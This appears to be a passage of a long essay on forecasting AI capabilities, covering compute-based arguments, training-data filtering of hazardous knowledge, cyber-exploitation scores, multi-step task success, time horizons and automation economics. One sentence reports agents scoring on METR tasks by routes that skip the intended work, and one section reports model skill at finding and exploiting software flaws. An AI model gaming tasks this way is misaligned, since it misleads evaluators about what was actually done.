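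Missing context differs from the other causes because a user can sometimes supply it. If a company gives a model access to its files, a weakness might quickly disappear without any change to the model. Forecasts based on tests without those files would then predict the capability too late. Long-term memory is harder to supply, since having old notes isn't the same as having learned from experience.

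### Erdil's case for forecasting from difficulty

If trends in test scores can't predict when models will succeed at tasks they now fail completely, forecasters need another method. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) proposes starting from what a task demands, including the computing power, data and feedback needed to learn it. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level, but he objects that people who extrapolate tend to imagine future AI as a better version of present AI.

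His examples are persuasive. In a 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne still expected computers to be good at tasks that programmers could specify in advance, a limit that deep learning soon removed. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a way to make predictions cheaply, before systems that generate text and images appeared. Computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include question answering, programming or mathematics.

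Erdil instead treats the human brain as proof of what is possible. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so training a person takes about 10^24 operations. A neural network with that much computing power, as much data as a person receives and an equally good learning algorithm should be able to do any mental task a person can. Erdil thinks developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but lack the algorithm.

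He then estimates how soon they might find one. Evolution found the brain's algorithm with at most 10^45 operations, and AI developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between the present total and evolution's limit. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. He rounds this to 20%, halves it because the model could be wrong, and then argues that the figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The calculation shows that a low probability needs an argument too, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption about factors of ten.

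Erdil predicts the order in which AI will master tasks using Moravec's observation that perception is harder for computers than reasoning. Human brains are probably much more efficient at seeing and moving than at scientific reasoning, because evolution has had far longer to improve those abilities. AI should therefore reach human level first on tasks where it has more data than people do and where the brain's algorithms are not especially good. Erdil concludes that science should be automated relatively early, although Eloundou and colleagues (2023) treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would be less affected by language models.

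The gap between GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and in counting fits this order. The prediction isn't impressive, because models were already better at science questions than at many visual tasks when Erdil made it. His method also provides no way to measure a data advantage or an algorithmic disadvantage. It can plausibly rank research ahead of plumbing, but it can't predict which of two research skills will come first or how far apart they will be.

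### Whether practice in one field helps in another

Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of video games and programming problems, whose results are easy to check. If what the model learns carries over to legal work, it will become competent at legal work soon after it can do the easily checked tasks. Otherwise, someone will have to collect legal data and let the model make mistakes on real cases.

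Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how far such transfer will go. Narayanan expects much of the learning to happen inside real organisations doing real work, which limits the speed of progress. A research assistant that writes a poor report wastes a little time, but a shopping agent that orders the wrong goods costs money, so people will be slower to let the shopping agent learn by trial and error. He therefore expects some tasks to come late because mistakes are expensive, as well as because data is hard to collect.

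Cotra thinks it plausible that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. In her view, models were already superhuman at some tasks but subhuman at noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If those two abilities reached human level, many messy tasks might become possible at about the same time, without separate work on each.

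They also disagree about whether models' competence will become more even. Narayanan suspected that reasoning models were making it more uneven, because they had improved most on tasks where answers were clearly right or wrong. Cotra agreed that competence was still uneven but thought it might even out all at once, because AI companies are aiming for a general system.

In the exchange, Narayanan says he would be impressed by any real-world skill developed wholly or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. A reliable agent would count even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. Benchmarks are weaker evidence because outsiders can't tell whether a model has transferred a skill or practised it. Researchers have given models a phrasebook for a language missing from their training data, but neither Cotra nor Narayanan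 finds the results conclusive, because the models did not become fluent.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Researchers also study transfer by training the same model twice, leaving one subject out of the training data the second time, and testing whether general learning makes up for the missing text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on biology related to biological weapons from their models' training data. They listed 6,178 technical terms and, in the main stage of training, dropped documents that contained two or more of them, 8.4% of the total. In a short final stage, their strict filter applied the same rule, while a weaker filter used a second program to keep documents that looked harmless. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

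The hazardous subject was represented by WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. With the weaker filter, the scores were:

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, without easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 33.9% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.6% | 76.7% |
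| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.2% | 55.8% |

The strict filter lowered the full WMDP-Bio score slightly further, to 39.9%. A model can score above the 25% expected from guessing without training on the subject, because always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. On the questions that are harder to guess, the filter removed about half of the model's advantage over chance. When the researchers had the filtered models rate each answer separately, without seeing the list of options, the models did no better than chance.

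The loss was also durable when the filtered models were retrained on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, although O'Brien and colleagues note that this is not a large amount in absolute terms.

The filtered models were mostly missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, they did well on questions about the withheld subject, so they could still read and reason about biology. A system with a search tool might recover much of what the filter removed, at least where the information is easy to find. But people can use a search engine too, so such a system might not give them much uplift.

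Rathi and Radford removed single tokens as well as whole documents from training data. They tried to withhold medicine while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing tokens slightly lowered their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. On medical questions with free-form answers, their correctness fell by a factor of ten or more.

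The largest model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead made it only as good as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. In both cases, the gap grew with model size.

A simplified calculation shows why it can grow. Suppose an ordinary model's error falls in proportion to C^(−b), where C is computing power, and a filtered model's error falls more slowly, in proportion to C^(−b′). If the two start level at C = 1, an ordinary model needs only C^(b′/b) to match a filtered model trained with C. The handicap is therefore

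C / C^(b′/b) = C^(1 − b′/b)

which rises with C whenever b′ is smaller than b. The filtered model still gets better at medicine as it grows, but it falls further behind a model that has read the missing text.

These results fit the contingent explanation of general capability, in which skills rise together because developers train all of them. Gains in general capability restored very little of the missing medical knowledge. But the models were small, and even the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model got fewer than half of the MMLU questions right. A leading model that can reason at length might work out some missing facts from related subjects, and neither experiment tested that. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in few documents. Studies that filtered toxic text did not get the same lasting benefit, perhaps because producing such text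 takes no special knowledge.

### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Hacking is harder to isolate than medicine because it depends on programming, which developers are keen to improve. It also has two parts that can develop separately: finding a flaw in software (a vulnerability), and building something that uses the flaw to do what the software should prevent (an exploit).

Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, and that the model's skill in this area probably comes from general improvement. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, the company presents the model's weakness at exploitation as deliberate. The natural comparison is with Mythos 5, a stronger model at hacking that Anthropic has withheld from general release. Anthropic tested both without their usual safeguards, so the scores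 reflect ability and not refusals:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in which the model found a flaw (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Programs fully exploited (OSS-Fuzz) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Attempts that produced a full exploit (Firefox 147) | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| Full exploits (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
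| Multi-stage scenarios completed (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The last column shows Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 as a fraction of Mythos 5's gain over the same model. By this measure, Opus 5 has caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and its gains on the other tests are between a third and three quarters as large as Mythos 5's.

Leaving out special training in exploitation may not hold that skill back. Opus 5 produced about six times as many working Firefox exploits as its predecessor, and Anthropic says it had no such training. If that is right, general improvement was enough for a very large gain in a hazardous skill.

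A single general ability could also produce the pattern in the table. If finding flaws is easier than exploiting them, two strong models can both score near the maximum on finding but far apart on exploiting. Opus 5 would then trail Mythos 5 on exploiting because it is slightly weaker overall. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The gap also varies with the test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable in simulated attacks on networks.

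Earlier evidence suggests finding flaws was the more mature skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index made mostly of exploitation tests, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is less clear how much Mythos Preview improved at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But they were also searching much harder, because Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If older models were already good at finding flaws, it is less surprising that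 Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 in this skill.

The jump in exploitation seems larger than general growth would explain. GPT-5 scored 150 on the general ECI in August 2025, and at 14 points a year, a model would reach about 162 ten months later. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, almost exactly on that trend. The comparison is rough because it sets a June model against an April preview and assumes that GPT-5 was on trend. Still, it suggests that someone watching only the general index would have been surprised by how well the Mythos models could exploit flaws.

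The scores fit two plausible explanations for this lead. Anthropic may have trained the Mythos models on security tasks, in which case it could have held back part of the skill by leaving those tasks out. Or the lead may come from improvements in coding and long independent work that the general index doesn't fully capture, in which case leaving out security tasks would have made little difference.

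Even if the first reading is right, restraint in training slowed exploitation without stopping it. The effect was much weaker than that of filtering on medicine, probably because Opus 5 still learned to program. Removing everything that helps with hacking would also remove much of what makes the model useful. Hazardous skills that depend on a small body of specialised facts look easier to hold back while general capability grows. To measure how much restraint reduces hacking ability, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without security tasks.

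## From single steps to whole tasks

Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are two steps of one attack, and most important projects have many more steps. Forecasters can rarely test a model on a whole project, so they split it into steps, estimate the chance of success at each one, and combine the estimates.

The simplest way to combine them assumes that every step must succeed and that success at one step doesn't change the odds at another. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the whole chain is

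p^n

For a project with 32 steps, this gives:

| Success per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Chain length at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 14 steps |
| 98.4% | 60% | 43 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 steps |

If the success rate on each step rises by 8.4 percentage points, the project goes from almost certain to fail to more likely than not to succeed. The capability would appear suddenly in tests of whole projects, even though tests of single steps would show only modest progress.

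Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around to find the chain length H that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Once p is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles H. Each doubling therefore needs a smaller gain in p than the last. A model needs 91.7% success per step to have an even chance of finishing a chain of 8 steps, 95.8% for 16 steps and 97.9% for 32. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only from 2024. If chains lengthened at those rates, success per step would rise from 90% to 98.4% in eight months to a year.

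Success per step may not stay constant, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total of the numbers as words came up. The models needed no outside knowledge and no plan. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. With a constant 99% success rate per step, it would still have been at 86% after 15 steps.

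The decline came partly from the growing length of the text and partly from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers, accuracy at step 100 fell further. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go. First-step accuracy is therefore a poor input to the product rule for models that answer without reasoning, and a better one for reasoning models.

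### A half-life for AI agents

Real projects rarely come with a list of equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by using the time a person would need. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already got. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

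where T50 is the 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

The formula also fixes the horizon at every other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

T80 = T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 × T50

and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T50. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one parameter fewer. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

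Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model poorly. On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.09 instead of 0.32. Opus 4.5 evidently failed at more short tasks, and succeeded at more long ones, than a single half-life would predict.

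The size of the mismatch is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also fits a single two-parameter curve to each model's results on both short and long tasks. If a model starts to solve very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

But the direction of the mismatch is consistent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. With horizons doubling every 131 days, a customer who needs 80% success would wait seven months longer than one who accepts 50% if the ratio is 0.32, and 15 months longer if it is 0.09.

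### Why the curve is too flat

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts a newer analysis that uses the formula

S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

where c sets the scale. When k is 1, this is the half-life model again. When k is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later minute. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15 between the 80% and 50% horizons, which is closer to the data. Opus 4.5 would need a k of about 0.48, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models, and Ord says he is puzzled by this.

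Another explanation, which Ord had already raised in a footnote to his first paper, is that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Across all the tasks, the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The combined curve makes the failure rate appear to fall during a task, even though it is constant within each one.

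Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve can't distinguish these explanations. Whenever a curve of the type METR uses has a ratio of a quarter or less, it could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mixture of tasks in which the failure rate rises.

Repeated runs can help show whether a model's failure rate stays constant, falls or rises during a task. If each task has a constant failure rate, a model is as likely to complete a task in both of two runs as it is to complete a task twice as long in one run. If the rate falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed, because the model is less likely to fail in the second half than in the first. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For all five leading models in the original suite, runs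 from different batches suggested a rising rate. In the newer suite, however, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

Even a rising failure rate could mean either that errors pile up as an agent works or that longer tasks are harder per minute. Zhao's method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. Still, the main evidence for a falling rate no longer holds, and uneven difficulty explains the flat curve without one. A single half-life per model is therefore too crude. Forecasters need one for each kind of task, and METR's suite is too small to provide them.

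The same problem makes very reliable performance almost impossible to forecast from these data. Ord notes that his newer formula and METR's curve fit about equally well, but his formula gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR thinks measuring the 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

### Failures that repeat

Agents tend to fail at the same tasks repeatedly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at sets of repeated runs of one model on one task. In 83% of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the model and the task's length.

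This changes the value of trying again. With independent attempts, an agent that succeeds with probability q succeeds at least once in m attempts with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m

An agent with a 3.4% chance of completing the 32-step project would have a 29% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts. But if the 3.4% means that the agent always completes one project in 29 and never completes the others, extra attempts at the same project don't help. Most real cases are somewhere in between. Extra attempts are also useful only if someone can recognise the successful one, which is easy for code with good tests and hard for a business plan.

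People who need success every time benefit when a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the same tasks. On a test of simulated customer service, GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight of its attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have completed only 2% of tasks all eight times. GPT-4o is an old model, but researchers at Princeton still find a substantial gap, in every model they tested, between solving a task at least once and solving it every time.

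Steps within a project can fail together too. Suppose the agent fails every step in 10% of projects because it can't read their file format, and makes no errors in the rest. It succeeds at 90% of steps, so the product rule gives a 3% success rate for 32-step projects, but the actual rate is 90%.

### Errors that someone repairs

The product rule treats every error as final, although people routinely notice mistakes and go back to fix them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides this into three abilities: detecting that something is wrong, locating the first error and correcting it. If an agent does all three with combined probability c, its success per step rises from p to

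p + (1 − p) × c

If an agent succeeds at 90% of steps and manages each part of the repair 80% of the time, then c is 0.51. Success per step rises to 95%, and the chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 20%. If the agent manages each part of the repair 90% of the time, the chance of completing 32 steps rises to 42%. This assumes that the agent never breaks a correct step while looking for errors.

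Models' ability to recover from failed steps seems to have improved early on. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found the newer one much better at changing course instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. Forecasts that assumed later models would share GPT-4's inability to recover would have been too pessimistic.

A developer can also build correction into the system around a model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the model answers each step several times until one answer is k votes ahead. If there are only two possible answers and the votes are independent, the right one wins with probability

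1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p at 90%, requiring a lead of three votes makes each step 99.9% reliable and completes a 32-step chain 96% of the time. This takes about four answers per step. A lead of eight is enough for a 90% chance of completing a million steps. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains are easier to complete than the product rule implies.

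Voting works only if the errors are independent. If a model misreads a step in the same way every time, voting confirms the mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that even on simple running totals, combining several answers did not match the gains from using a larger model. Voting also requires dividing a project into small steps whose answers can be compared. That is plausible for a puzzle, but much less plausible for a research project whose next step depends on judgement.

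### Other routes and missing steps

A list of steps usually describes how people do a job, and an AI system may do it differently. This matters most when one step is far harder than the rest. For example, in a chain of 32 steps, 31 might succeed 98% of the time and one only 2% of the time. The average success rate is 95%, which would suggest a 19% chance of completing the chain, but the actual chance is 1%. An agent that found a way around the hard step would finish 53% of the time without improving at any step on the list.

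Having several ways past an obstacle helps even if each one is unlikely to work. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. Agents can also find routes that earn points without doing the intended work. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks because agents could easily score this way.

Steps missing from the list have the opposite effect. If a forecaster overlooks five necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the true chance is about a third of the estimate. Such steps are easy to overlook because experienced people hardly notice doing them, such as finding out what the client meant, asking a colleague for access and realising that last month's decision no longer applies. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others.

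Combining steps also adds difficulty. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models were much more accurate at looking up numbers alone, or adding them alone, than at doing both in turn. A forecaster who tested the two skills separately would have overestimated the models' accuracy on the combined task, even though it involved nothing else.

### Bottlenecks and the O-ring model

Economists met the product rule long before there were AI agents. In 1993 Michael Kremer described production in which one bad step ruins the whole, and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a simplified version, expected output is

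Y = B × q1 × q2 × … × qn

where B is the value of a perfect product and each q is the quality of the work at one step. The benefit of improving a step is B times the product of all the other q values. If nine other steps are 90% reliable, that product is 0.39, and if they are 99% reliable, it is 0.91. The same improvement in the tenth step is then worth 2.4 times as much.

This means that making some steps more reliable raises the value of the people who do the others, a point that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes from the economist David Autor. It also means that the date when a whole task can be automated depends on the step that models master last, so progress at steps they already do well hardly changes that date.

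*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to companies that use AI for several steps in a row. A worker checks only the final result, so each added step saves a separate check but makes the result less likely to be right.

Suppose AI has success rates of 95%, 80% and 95% at three successive steps, checking a result takes 10 minutes, and the AI repeats its work until the result passes. The middle step alone requires an average of 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 minutes of checking, so a person who can do it in 12 minutes is faster. But if the person does that step, the AI's work on the other two must be checked separately, and all three steps take 33 minutes. If AI does the whole chain and only the final result is checked, they take 10 / (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95), or about 14 minutes, so a company should automate the middle step even though a person is faster at it.

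The order in which companies automate steps therefore depends on where the steps are in the workflow, as well as on how good AI is at each one. Small improvements in AI may change nothing until automating a longer chain of steps becomes worthwhile, and then companies switch several steps to AI at once. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their O-ring model, workers spend the time that automation frees on the remaining tasks, and companies again automate several tasks at once.

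Demirer and colleagues find some support for the theory in data on how people use Claude. AI does neighbouring steps together more often than would be expected by chance, and among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbours it also does. The pattern appears both in business processes whose order practitioners had written down and in occupations whose tasks a language model had put in order. It fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because neighbouring steps may share features that make them suitable for AI.

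### How much faster the whole job gets

Even perfect automation of most steps leaves the rest to be done at the old speed. If AI takes over a fraction f of the working time and does that part s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If steps that take 80% of a job's time (f = 0.8) are done 10 times faster (s = 10), the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. Even if those steps became instant, the job would go at most 5 times faster. Automating 90% of the time would raise that maximum to 10 times, so the extra 10% can add more speed than the first 80%.

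The fraction is the share of working time, not the share of tasks. AI that handles 80% of the items on a list might cover only 30% of the hours, which limits the speedup to 1.4 times. Prompting and checking add to the time that remains. If checking takes a tenth of the original hours, the fivefold limit falls to 3.3. In discussing its time horizons, METR similarly argues that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so helping it takes longer each time.

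The limit also assumes that the job needs fixed proportions of everything. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a more flexible formula, in which a number ρ describes how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If automated work becomes practically free and people move to the remaining share r, output grows by a factor of

r^(1/ρ − 1)

With r at 20%, a very large negative ρ gives the familiar fivefold gain, a ρ of −4 gives 7.5 and a ρ of −1 gives 25. The gain is larger when a team can substitute the work that has sped up for the work that hasn't. A research team with unlimited data analysis, for example, might get by with fewer experiments. Fivefold is a firm limit on how much faster the same job can go, but a much weaker limit on how much more a reorganised team could produce, because nobody has measured ρ well for most kinds of work.

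### When strengths make up for weaknesses

The effect of uneven competence depends on the task. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time with one skill and 30% with another, while a second model succeeds 60% of the time with both. A benchmark that averages the two skills gives each model 60%.

| What the task needs | Uneven model (90%, 30%) | Even model (60%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 27% | 36% |
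| Either skill | 93% | 84% |
| Both, with a person who supplies the second 95% of the time | 86% | 57% |

Some mathematics problems can be solved with either algebra or geometry, so a model that is very good at one can solve them even if it is poor at the other. Booking a trip requires the right date, the right city and a valid payment, so a model that gets any of these wrong fails the task. An index of general capability should forecast success better on the mathematics problems, because it also lets strengths offset weaknesses. For tasks like booking a trip, the model's weakest necessary skill is a better predictor.

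A person who does the steps the model can't do can turn a task of the second sort into one of the first. The uneven model performs worse than the other model when working alone, but much better as an assistant. This is one reason uplift to people can arrive well before a system can do the whole task, and why testing the model alone may miss that uplift.

### When the forecast is too low, too high or about right

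Multiplying the success rates of individual steps should underestimate success on the whole task when an agent can repair its errors, when a few impossible projects account for most failures, or when there is a way around the hardest step. It should also do so when users can make many attempts and recognise a success. Software meets several of these conditions, because tests reveal errors and it is easy to try again after a failed run.

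The forecast will probably be too high when the list omits context, coordination or the work of joining steps. Step tests often add to the error by giving the model a clean starting point prepared by someone else, when in a real project it would start from its own earlier mistakes. Averaging over steps increases the error further if one of them is nearly impossible.

A forecast of whole-task success based on single-step success rates should be about right for long sequences of similar steps, if testers measure each step under the conditions of the full project and errors are independent and final. Few valuable projects meet these conditions. A forecast can also be right by luck, when the agent's repairs happen to offset steps the forecast left out, but it will then go wrong as soon as the agent gets better at repair.

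A few trials of whole projects can show whether an estimate based on single steps is too high or too low. Suppose an agent is expected to complete 3% of 32-step projects, based on a 90% success rate per step, but it completes 30%. Its effective success rate per step is then 96.3%, and at that rate it would complete 9% of projects twice as long. But if the 30% it completes are the projects that suit it, it could complete close to 30% of the longer ones too. Repeating the trials on the same projects would help to distinguish these cases.

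## Whether tasks become doable suddenly or gradually

Testing how well models do a task today gives useful warning only if their success rates rise slowly. If models went from failing at it to doing it reliably within a few months, forecasters would often notice the capability only after it had arrived.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, appear abruptly as language models grow. On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, smaller models scored no better than chance, but models past a certain size scored well above it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring could be creating the jumps, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises.

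*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a pass mark applied to a quality that rises smoothly. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve whose average rises by one standard deviation with each generation. If the pass mark is three standard deviations above the first generation's average, the pass rates of the first six generations are 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Someone who saw only the pass rates would think the ability was almost absent in the second generation and well established by the fifth, even though quality rose by the same amount each time.

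Scoring probably explains many reported jumps, but perhaps not all. Du and colleagues found tasks on which an ability appeared only once a model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain value, and finer scoring did not remove this threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures, though only in small models. Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that some real jumps might exist, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether abilities appear suddenly depends on the task.

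Finer scoring can give early warning of a jump that appears only because a test has a pass mark, but not of a sudden jump in the underlying ability. Users may experience both as sudden, since a program that almost works is often no more useful than one that doesn't work at all.

Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. To forecast the order in which tasks become doable, it helps more to know how success varies with task length and how that relationship changes as models improve. Two large measurements of this produced very different results.

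### A steep curve and a shallow one

METR's measurement uses about 230 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) then fits this curve to each model's results:

expected success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. This is the same S-curve Epoch AI uses for the ECI, with the logarithm of a task's length in place of its difficulty. With base-10 logarithms, each tenfold increase in length divides the odds of success (the chance of success over the chance of failure) by e^β. METR's average slope is about 2.0 in these units, so the odds of success are about seven times lower on a task ten times longer.

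In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR first estimated that h had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. METR's revised suite gives 196 days since 2019. The estimated pace depends on the choice of tasks. The old suite gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024, compared with 131 and 89 on the revised suite. In March METR also corrected a mistake in its calculation, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

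The other measurement comes from the MIT FutureTech research group. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI output on ordinary job tasks. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. GPT-4 picked out the ones where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, and GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of them, each a self-contained scenario of about 150 words.

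Each example went to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models answered in no more than 700 words. People who had worked in the occupation for at least six months scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

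Models scored 7 or more on 60% of these attempts, and longer tasks were only slightly harder. The slope was 0.27, so a tenfold increase in length lowered success by about 6.6 percentage points. Here is what the two slopes imply for a model that completes 60% of one-hour tasks:

| Length of task | METR's slope (2.0) | Mertens and colleagues' slope (0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 92% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
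| 10 hours | 17% | 53% |
| 100 hours | 3% | 47% |

Mertens and colleagues calculated a slope of 1.08 from METR's data. This is probably lower than METR's own figure because they pooled weak and strong models, which flattens the curve. It is still four times as steep as the slope they found in their own data.

### What the slopes mean for dates

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern "crashing waves". A small improvement in AI makes a big difference to tasks near the edge of what models can do and hardly any difference to the rest, so workers who do those tasks see AI go from useless to good in a short time. In the shallow pattern, which they call "rising tides", success improves slowly on tasks of every length.

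The slopes and growth rates together determine how long the change takes. If METR's horizons double every 131 days, success on software tasks of a given length rises from 20% to 80% in about 20 months. With a doubling time of 89 days, it takes just over a year. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by 0.41 a year for the best models, and at that rate the same increase takes nearly seven years. So even at METR's rates the change takes a year or more, which is fast for an industry but leaves time for several rounds of testing.

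Doubling times can make gradual progress look sudden. Mertens and colleagues find that the length of task completed at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, slightly faster than METR's fastest estimate. But when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success greatly increases the length of task completed at a given rate. The doubling time can then be short even though little changes for users. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

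Both curves are averages, and an average can rise smoothly while individual tasks change abruptly. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A later model may well succeed almost every time on some of the tasks GPT-5 always fails. The MIT survey can't show whether job tasks behave the same way, because no rater saw a model attempt the same example repeatedly.

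### Length or field

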